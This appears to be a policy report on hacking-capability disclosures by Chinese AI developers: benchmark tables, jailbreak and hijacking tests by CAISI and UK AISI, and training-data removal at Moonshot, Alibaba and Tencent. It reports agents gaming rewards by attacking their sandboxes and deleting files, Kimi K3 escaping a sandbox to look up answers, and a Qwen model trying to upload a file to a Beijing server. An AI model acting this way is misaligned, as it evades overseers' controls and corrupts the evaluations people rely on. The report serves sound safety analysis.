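| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 80.0 | – | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 74.3 | 33.7 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 22.1 |

On ExploitGym, V4.1-Flash scored more than eight times as high as V4-Flash. It scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol on the two benchmarks where GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it led on CyberGym. DeepSeek presented the results as a new best for open models. It noted that the skills were dual-use (useful for both attack and defence) and encouraged people to use them responsibly, for example to find and fix flaws. The report describes no other precaution against misuse of the model's hacking skills.

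The table also gives hacking scores for V4-Pro, months after DeepSeek released it. The table lists the model only as V4-Pro, so it isn't clear whether the scores are for the April version or the August one.

These scores probably understate what V4.1-Flash can do. DeepSeek used the model's highest reasoning setting, but did not report giving it specialist hacking tools or using a version trained not to refuse. The set-up affected scores on other benchmarks in the report. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the score ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% depending on the agent software around the model. On ProgramBench, another programming test, a team of agents reached 30.0% after eight hours, while the best result for a single agent was 20.4%. An attacker could also use a team of agents, but DeepSeek did not report testing teams on the hacking benchmarks.

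The scores could instead be too high, because DeepSeek saw the model looking for shortcuts during tests. In CyberGym, for instance, it decompiled core Ubuntu Linux packages to find vulnerabilities, despite DeepSeek's precautions against cheating. If such shortcuts earned points, the score overstates how well the model did the intended task, though finding an unintended way in is also a hacking skill.

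On 17 October, DeepSeek released new weights for the model. vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, recommends them over the originals in its guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The guide calls the update minor, but the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 31.2% to 42.3%. Hacking relies on similar skills, so the September scores may understate what the current version can do.

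The V4.1-Flash report includes no test for loss of human control, but its section on training infrastructure has some relevant evidence. DeepSeek trained the model's agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), running millions at once. Agents often tried to earn rewards without doing the task. Some exploited recently disclosed flaws, including one in AppArmor, a Linux security tool, and some got answers from the servers that supply software packages. Others deleted critical files or the whole file system, and DeepSeek described some of the crashes as unintentional. It responded by tightening the access rules for each sandbox, partly with AppArmor itself, and by limiting network traffic. An agent that crashed its environment failed the task.

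This disclosure is unusually frank, and it concerns propensity as well as capability, since nobody had asked the agents to attack their sandboxes. But DeepSeek gave no figures for how often the attacks happened or succeeded, and it didn't report whether any agent escaped or whether the finished model still behaves this way. A proper loss-of-control test would cover these questions.

### What DeepSeek's website tells users

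DeepSeek's *Transparency* page lists models with their release dates, technical reports and model cards. In late April 2026, it listed V4 and V3.2. The V4 model card contains no dangerous capability results.

DeepSeek has a separate disclosure page for ordinary users, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. There it explains how language models work, where the training data comes from, why models make things up, and how users can keep their data out of training. DeepSeek also says it runs safety assessments and red-team tests, but it doesn't describe these tests or give any results.

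The page's section on misuse lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as widely recognised concerns. It does not list cyberattacks or weapons, even though the filter standards in the R1 paper cover both. DeepSeek also says it removes hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringements from its training data, but does not mention removing material that would help someone build a weapon. Such filtering is one of the few safeguards that would still work after someone downloads the weights.

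Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, drew on the page. It gave DeepSeek credit for explaining how it processes data, but not for identifying its main data sources.

### Whether peer review or regulation made a difference

The best evidence that peer review led DeepSeek to disclose more comes from *Nature*'s own news story, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, which reported that DeepSeek added details about the training data and R1's safety in response to reviewers' comments. R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, called this a welcome precedent and argued that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks.

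The added information was substantial, and some of it was unflattering. It included the finding that DeepSeek's downloadable model gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreak prompts, which a company seeking only good publicity would probably have left out. The review also led DeepSeek to disclose more on other subjects. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the *Nature* paper acknowledged that the training data might have included output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

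A request from CAICT may also have contributed to the safety report. CAICT had asked signatories for details of their safety practice by March 2025, so DeepSeek may have had some of the material ready. However, the news story directly credits the peer reviewers, and no similar evidence links the report to CAICT.

The improvement also came through journal review, which took place after the weights were public, too late to affect the release. It didn't clearly last in later reports. The contents list of *DeepSeek-V4* has no safety section, and the evaluations in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* include no refusal or jailbreak tests, so for that model readers can't make even the comparison that the R1 paper allowed.

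The main evidence that regulation prompted DeepSeek's disclosures is its disclosure page, which the South China Morning Post reported was published as Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. DeepSeek said the page was meant to help people use its models, but the emphasis on lawful data, user rights and warning labels on AI-generated text fits a response to regulators fairly well. If regulation was the cause, it led DeepSeek to describe its procedures, whereas the test results came from peer review.

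Neither seems to explain the hacking scores. DeepSeek published them in a performance table alongside results for coding and office work, where higher scores help sell the model. Commercial incentives can therefore lead developers to publish capability results in cybersecurity, where customers pay for skill at finding flaws. These incentives are much less likely to lead to published results on biological or chemical weapons, because no developer wants to advertise a high score. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on releasing weights is its first published attempt to set rules for such decisions.

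## Zhipu's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and other model families

Zhipu published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, a month before DeepSeek did the same for V4.1-Flash. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In November, Alibaba and Tencent announced that they had kept attack skills out of their new models' training data. Tencent added that its tests had found no increased risk, while reports of Alibaba's launch include no test results. MiniMax, Baidu and ByteDance are not known to have published any dangerous capability results for their newest models.

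### GLM-5.2 and the American assessment

Zhipu's earlier launches were about what its models could do for customers. When it launched GLM-5 in early 2026, it promoted the model's ability to work alone for long periods. For example, GLM-5 finished a simulated year of running a vending-machine business with $4,432. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. It called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

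The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared such claims with its own results. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu had published no results on the model's cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent act against its user.

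CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that its set-up worked correctly. It then ran two hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. CTF-Archive consists of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

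| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | – | 32 (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it was released. Its capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The table probably overstates the American models' lead for ordinary users, because CAISI tested those models without the filters in their public versions. Downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 have no such filters.

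Other testers reached conclusions similar to CAISI's, which matters because CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing, and about as good as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, put the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios it tried in Irregular's tests. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in, then failed to complete the remaining steps.

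GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each of which had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Public jailbreaks rarely helped and often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for a working exploit without stating such a purpose. An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the motive. The result also suggests that refusals did not lower the model's ExploitBench score.

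GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers on compliance and detail but not on accuracy, so the results don't show whether the model's advice would work. CAISI also did not test a version with the refusal training removed, which anyone with the weights could make.

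One of the results missing from Zhipu's disclosures was favorable. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, and none ever worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the American models. Zhipu would probably have published this result if it had been leaving out only unflattering ones, so it seems more likely that Zhipu had not run these tests or did not think anyone choosing a model would want to see them.

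The assessment is dated 8 July, three weeks after the weights came out. During those three weeks, a company deciding whether to install GLM-5.2 could read about its coding ability, but Zhipu had published nothing showing that the model would build exploits on request.

### The hacking scores and the delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. This time, it mentioned the model's hacking ability near the top of the announcement. The model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives scores on three cyber benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn them into attacks.

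| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | 105 of 869 | 29 of 869 | 216 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 130 of 869 | 39 of 869 | 293 of 869 |

Axios summarized these results in the headline *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That description is more accurate for finding flaws, where GLM-5.3 slightly outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, than for exploiting them, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks. Much of the harm in a cyberattack depends on the ability to exploit flaws.

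Zhipu described its tests in more detail than DeepSeek did. It ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, at the highest reasoning setting. It set no time limit for CyberGym, turned off web tools, and blocked most internet addresses so that the model couldn't look up the answers. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 25 more tasks with a six-hour limit than with a two-hour limit, so an attacker who let it run longer could probably do more with it. The card doesn't mention a version trained not to refuse, or any specialist hacking tools.

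The card also includes cyber scores for GLM-5.2, which had been released two months earlier. Zhipu reported 24.4% on ExploitBench, close to CAISI's 21.4%, although the two used different agent software and Zhipu pooled the model's results over three revisions of each task. The similar scores are some reason to trust Zhipu's figures for GLM-5.3. The card also lists a CyberGym score of 83.3% for the August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek later published the same score for "V4-Pro", so it was probably describing the August version.

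GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model, and Zhipu attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to later training. That training more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks the model could solve in six hours. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another group could in principle have trained it to improve the same skills, though it would have needed a lot of computing power and suitable practice tasks. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 were accurate for the model as released, but they were a poor guide to what it could do after further training.

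Zhipu called the new ability "emergent" and wrote that it had developed faster than expected. Axios reported that Zhipu had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Although "emergent" might suggest that the ability was unintended, both accounts can be true if Zhipu was training the model to find flaws and was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them. According to the card, the gains were largest in the later stages of an attack.

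Because of these abilities, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls and gave access to selected security partners. Zhipu went further than DeepSeek by giving a safety reason for the delay. The hacking scores of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had no visible effect on its release.

The delay may have done more for defenders than for the safety of the model. Zhipu said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Attackers can't use GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws that are fixed before the weights come out, at least on systems whose owners install the fixes, but two weeks is a short time to write and install them. Strengthening the model's refusals would have helped less, since people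 can remove them from downloaded weights, and Zhipu acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

Zhipu also had a reasonable case for open release, because filters that stop attackers can also stop people responding to an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models, after guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests.

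*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a more lasting approach, requiring organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Zhipu's launch by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are close to the best available. OpenAI competes with those models, but Zhipu's own delay shows that the company also took the risk seriously.

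Zhipu explained why it delayed releasing the weights, but it set no threshold for extending the delay. It announced the length of the delay at the outset, which suggests that it expected to release the weights unless something went badly wrong. The card contains no results from the two-week safety evaluation, no safety section, no refusal or jailbreak scores, and no biology tests. The technical report it refers to is the one for GLM-5, from February, which predates the gains in hacking ability. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a single month. It also lists 37 compressed versions, which need less powerful hardware.

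With its next flagship, GLM-5.4, Zhipu again waited for a safety evaluation, this time before most outside developers could use the model at all.

### Whether Zhipu has a frontier safety framework

By signing the Seoul commitments, Zhipu agreed to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025. METR lists no published framework from Zhipu, but the Future of Life Institute credited it with one in November 2025.

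The institute may have been relying on Zhipu's own description. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains a July 2025 questionnaire in which Seoul signatories were asked to choose the highest description that fitted their framework. One option was "Published & Implementation in progress", which is almost exactly how the institute later described Zhipu's framework.

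The two organisations may also define "framework" differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers protocols that set out how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability, so a general statement about responsible AI would not qualify.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) named five companies that had published and updated "fuller frameworks": Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This wording doesn't rule out a shorter framework from Zhipu. The index also criticized the five companies' frameworks, which sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

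The release of GLM-5.3 was a good opportunity to use a framework. Zhipu was worried about the model, had test scores to compare with a threshold, and had to decide what to do with the weights. Yet the model card mentions no framework. If Zhipu has one, it had no visible influence on the most difficult release decision the company has publicly explained.

### Alibaba's Qwen models

Alibaba has published far less than Zhipu about the harm its models could do if misused. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* drew on Alibaba's 2025 technical report for Qwen3 but gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. The Qwen3 report gives the amount of data, 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 119 languages and dialects, and lists broad types of material such as code, books and scientific text. This isn't enough to tell whether the data included, say,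 detailed laboratory methods for working with dangerous viruses.

Alibaba documented a later flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, less thoroughly. As of August 2026, it had published neither a technical report nor a model card for the model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But it was offering the weights under a custom licence. Zhipu, a competitor, provides some evidence of the model's hacking ability in its card for GLM-5.3, which gives Qwen3.8-Max 78.5% on CyberGym, slightly above both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

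*Model Governance*, on Alibaba's corporate website, describes safety evaluation as one phase of a process that runs from algorithm design to content generation. It also prohibits some uses of Qwen, which "must not be used to cause harm". These rules give Alibaba grounds to cut off a customer of its hosted service, but they have little effect on someone who has downloaded the weights and intends to cause harm.

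In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere, which sells competing models, said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to Stan. Cohere could run its own test because the model was open. The incident concerns how the model tends to behave, but one reported case can't show how often this happens or why.

Alibaba put more emphasis on safety when it launched Qwen4-Max in November. According to the Spanish news agency EFE (2026), Alibaba removed training data to limit cyberattacks. Stan's account includes no score for the effect of this step or of the added safety training on weapons risks.

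Such a score would be useful because a developer's intentions are not a reliable guide to what its model can do. GLM-5.3, for example, became better at hacking faster than Zhipu expected. The comparison has limits, because Zhipu was deliberately training GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, while Alibaba was trying to avoid attack skills. But Qwen4-Max is good at programming, which is useful for attacks. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is closer to the command-line work that hacking involves, it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 (59.6) and Kimi K3.1 (67.2). That gap is consistent with the data removal having worked, but it could have many other causes.

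A simple, direct test would be for Alibaba to run Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max on CyberGym and ExploitGym, which Zhipu and DeepSeek have already used. If Qwen4-Max were better at general coding but no better at building exploits, that would be fairly good evidence that the change in data had made a difference. The result would also be useful to other developers, who want to know whether they can keep defensive skills without the offensive ones.

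Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, but it designed a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, to run on users' own machines. The smaller model's weights are now public, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Removing dangerous training data matters more for this model than for Qwen4-Max, because that protection remains after users download the weights. The smaller model is likely to be less capable, but a score on a hacking test would be the best way to check.

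### Qwen3Guard

In September 2025, Alibaba also released Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers that anyone can use to judge whether text is safe. According to Instant Consumer Technology Team's *Inside Qwen's Midnight Release*, Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled examples and released it in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Qwen4-Max, by comparison, has 2.4 trillion parameters.

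Qwen3Guard comes in two versions. Guard-Gen judges a whole piece of text, such as a user's request or a finished answer. Guard-Stream checks an answer token by token while the main model is writing it. If a company runs a chatbot on an open-weight model and a user asks it for ransomware, the classifier can flag the request before the chatbot sees it. If a disguised request gets through, Guard-Stream can flag the answer once it starts to turn into ransomware, and the company's software can cut it off. DeepSeek advised developers who use R1 to add a filter of this kind, and Qwen3Guard makes that cheaper.

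However, releasing a filter doesn't show what the model behind it can do. The filter's test scores measure how often it agrees with the people who labelled the examples. If a company replaced its chatbot's model with one that could write much better ransomware, those scores would stay the same, but each request that got past the filter would do more damage. To measure the difference, testers would have to switch the filter off and test the model itself.

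Attackers who run a model themselves can leave the filter out. Even on a hosted service, a filter that looks for harmful text may miss an attack, because the code and commands can look like those of a legitimate security test. GLM-5.2 showed a similar weakness in CAISI's tests, where it refused openly malicious requests but built exploits when testers did not mention a malicious purpose.

### Tencent and the other developers

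Tencent's announcement of Hy4 on 4 November 2026 went further than Alibaba's by including conclusions from tests. The company had limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, states that Tencent left out material on making hacking tools, breaking into other people's systems and probing them for weaknesses, and instead trained Hy4 to find software flaws and help fix them. Chang's *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026) reports that the restrictions were also meant to reduce the risk of misuse in harmful biological research.

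Tencent's security staff then tested the model. They found no sign of increased risk that people could use it to hack software or get around protections, and they concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. The biology conclusion is unusual for a Chinese developer because it addresses what the model could help someone do, not just whether it refuses to answer.

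However, both conclusions are hard to interpret as reported at the launch, without named tests or scores. "Raised" and "substantially" also imply a comparison, perhaps with earlier models or a search engine, and the result depends heavily on which baseline Tencent chose. These details belong in the safety evaluation card that Tencent later released with the weights. Since Tencent also supplied fine-tuning resources, the most relevant test would be of a version of Hy4 retrained to cause harm.

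The card came too late for some users of the wider model family. Tencent had released the weights of Hy4 flash on 18 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026), so people could download that model two days before Tencent published the card for Hy4. The model card for an August preview, Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, lists security experts among the staff whose work shaped the preview's training data. Much of their work may have been defensive, but the data limits that Tencent announced for Hy4 in November don't necessarily apply to the preview.

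Tencent has also disclosed an incident that bears on human control. In October, it reported that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had behaved unexpectedly. While browsing the web, the agents had looked for information on Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. Tencent said that its own models were not responsible and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter control over agents' internet access and closer monitoring. Like DeepSeek's account of agents attacking their sandboxes, the report described a problem that arose during other work, not the result of a test for loss of control.

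| Developer | Newest models | Safety section | Dangerous capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 and Hy4 flash, November 2026 | Separate safety evaluation card for Hy4 | For Hy4, the company's conclusions on hacking and biology |
| MiniMax | M4, December 2026 | None known | None known |
| Baidu | A new model in November 2026 | None known | None known |
| ByteDance | Doubao (hosted) and Seed-OSS (open) series | None known | None known |

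The entries for MiniMax, Baidu and ByteDance are less certain than the findings about Zhipu. Anyone can check the public GLM-5.3 card and confirm that it has no biology tests, but the other three companies could have published results in documents that attracted little attention. MiniMax has the clearest obligation of the three because it signed the Seoul commitments.

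## Moonshot's Kimi models and the reported cut in hacking ability

In October 2026, Moonshot published hacking scores for two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one trained with security-related data and one trained without it. No other Chinese developer is known to have published such a comparison. On Moonshot's own test, the version trained with the data solved 90.5% of the problems, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%. Kimi K3, the July predecessor, had solved 33.3%. Based on these percentages, the test appears to have had only 21 problems, in which case the released version solved two fewer than the other version.

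### Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, with open weights under a modified MIT licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Moonshot is not known to have published a safety evaluation of the model, but outside researchers wrote one, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. CAISI had earlier evaluated another Kimi model, K2 Thinking, partly for political censorship, which is a content safety issue. It found that the model followed about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

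Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* compares the model with five rivals on more than 40 benchmarks but has no section on hazards. Hacking comes up only in a footnote about Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, which has 80 tasks, some of them on cybersecurity. Moonshot gave no separate score for the cybersecurity tasks. It reported how often the American models refused (10 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and three times for GPT-5.5), since refusals lower a rival's score, but gave no such count for K3.

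Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testers, came out on 23 July, when Moonshot could still withhold the weights. It covers only hacking. The testers used two tests. ExploitBench is a set of 41 Chrome browser flaws that CAISI had already used to test GLM-5.2. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into the network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

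| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks taken to code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | Up to 7 of 10 |

The 76.2% average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 earned its 32% for early stages such as crashing the browser engine or reading its memory, and it never ran code of its choice. The gap is large, but with a sample of 41, K3's true success rate at running such code could be as high as about 9%.

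The network test is less reassuring, because K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who could keep retrying would need about ten attempts on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

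K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their safeguards, so their lead is smaller for ordinary users than the table shows.

The results were preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Still, they gave people deciding whether to use the weights some information Moonshot hadn't provided.

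Some commentators thought Moonshot's training methods might explain K3's hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, training K3 on Fable's best answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the hacking scores support this allegation. They are weak evidence for it, because a model with little practice at building exploits would get the same scores, and K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built on K3, became much better at building them after more training.

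Moonshot later published the weights together with a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. In August, K3 attracted attention again when it escaped from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalled two months later. That concerns human control, which Moonshot's card doesn't discuss either. (The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned takes up evaluation awareness in an older model, Kimi K2.6.)

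### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro's training

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's long initial training on text. Moonshot says on its Kimi site that it ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task at once. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the fullest account of the company's response. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix and to security material scattered through the general data for mid-training, an intermediate stage that uses more selected data than the first stage. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security-related data from both and kept the general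 coding tasks.

Maier comments that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That probably describes Moonshot's intentions accurately, but the reinforcement learning included security tasks, and a model that practises such tasks will get better at them. Zhipu's description of GLM-5.3's hacking ability as "emergent" has the same weakness.

Moonshot had few other options for an open release. AISI pointed out that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access. K3 had also attempted the attacks that the government testers set, despite its refusal training. Alibaba and Tencent announced similar data removals within a month.

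The removal affected only two late stages of training, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in its initial training on text. When researchers call data filtering the safeguard that is hardest to undo, they usually mean filtering that starts with that initial training, so that the model never learns the material.

### How much difference the removal made

Moonshot measured the effect on xdev-bench-hard, an unpublished internal test. According to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), the problems reproduce real flaws in the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server, the VirGL graphics system and two programs that run JavaScript. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and must write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment with the usual defences switched on. It must also retrieve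 a hidden string as proof. The model gets up to three attempts per problem, with no strict limit on time or output length.

No published account gives the number of problems, but the scores allow a good guess. If each score is a share of problems solved, 33.3% requires a total that divides by three and 85.7% requires one that divides by seven, unless the test has more than 200 problems. The total is therefore 21, or a multiple of it. A test with 42 problems would also fit, but only if all four models had solved an even number, which would happen by luck about one time in 16. So 21 is much the most likely. (Three separately counted attempts at seven problems would give the same fractions, but Maier describes the score as the share solved within three attempts.)

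| Model | Score (%) | Problems solved, if there are 21 | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 | 17–55 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 | 60–92 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 | 65–95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5 | 19 | 71–97 |

The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro solved two more problems than the filtered version. If removing the security data had no effect and the versions differed on two problems by chance, both differences would favour the unfiltered version a quarter of the time. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the effect that runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 13. There is no reason to expect removing security data to improve a model's hacking, so a small or moderate fall is the most sensible reading, but the test can't distinguish a small fall from a moderate one.

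The improvement over K3 is much clearer. K3.1 Pro solved ten more problems than K3 even after the removal, and the interval for that difference, from 18 to 67 points, is well above zero. Without the removal, it would have solved twelve more. By Moonshot's own figures, the company therefore removed about a sixth of the hacking ability that its new training had added.

The removal may have had a larger effect than the headline scores suggest. The unfiltered version scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. The scores also count a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If every problem were equally hard, solving 90.5% within three attempts would mean succeeding on about 54% of single attempts, and 81.0% would mean about 42%. That is a bigger drop, but an attacker can usually try more than once, so the three-attempt score is probably the better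 guide to the risk.

Removing the data may also have reduced the model's memory of specific flaws more than its skill at hacking. The test problems come from recently disclosed flaws, and people often publish explanations of how to exploit such flaws. If the removed data included explanations of the flaws in the test, the filtered model would do worse on those but might be as good as the unfiltered model at exploiting flaws that nobody had written about.

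Despite its name, xdev-bench-hard seems fairly easy for an exploit test. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on it, while DeepSeek reports that the same model scored only 15.3% on ExploitGym. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's problems but did not achieve code execution with any of the 41 browser flaws. The hint may partly explain this. Antipov warns against taking the 81% to mean that Kimi could break into eight out of any ten programs, and these results support his warning.

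Moonshot could settle most of this by running both versions on ExploitGym. That test has 869 tasks, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, and a real difference of 9.5 points would be clear. The test Moonshot used was small and secret, but the company deserves credit for the design of its experiment. It trained two versions with the same recipe on different data and reported both scores, including one that did not reflect very well on its safeguard.

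### Where coding ends and hacking begins

Moonshot said it had removed "cyber-related" data, but that term has no obvious boundary. Suppose a training task asks the model to fix a mail server that crashes when it receives a very long address. This is ordinary debugging, the kind of task Moonshot kept. But to fix the crash, the model has to identify that the program is writing past the end of a block of memory, and an attacker would start from the same observation. A strict filter would therefore throw out a lot of useful programming practice, while a loose one would leave in most of what a hacker needs to know.

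According to Antipov, Moonshot responds to the complaint that its model remains so strong at hacking by arguing that skill at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of steps improves a model's hacking even when nobody trains it to hack. The jump from 33.3% to 81.0% fits this explanation well, since it happened with the security data removed. But the jump could also have happened because the filter missed a good deal of security material. Outsiders could distinguish between these explanations only if Moonshot described how its filter worked and what share of the data it removed.

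If Moonshot's reply is right, it is also a reason to expect less from data removal. Every developer wants its next model to be better at programming, and hacking ability would grow with programming ability, whatever data the developer leaves out. This would also apply to the data removals at Alibaba and Tencent. Data removal could still slow the growth, but it would be unwise to rely on it to keep an open model below a fixed level of danger for long.

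### Whether the cut would survive fine-tuning

Anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights can train it further on the kind of data Moonshot removed. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the lost ability, and that Moonshot offered no independent evidence that its method would hold up.

It might be fairly easy, because the model already knows how to program and solves most of the test problems. Public collections of capture-the-flag challenges and accounts of old exploits could replace at least some of the missing data. But K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and reinforcement learning on a model that large takes far more computing power than most criminals have, though a government would have enough.

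Moonshot is best placed to find out because it has the removed data. It could retrain the released version on that data and report how much computing power it took to get back to 90.5%. If retraining took only a few days on a modest number of chips, the removal would offer very little protection, but if it were expensive, the removal would be a serious safeguard, at least against attackers without much money.

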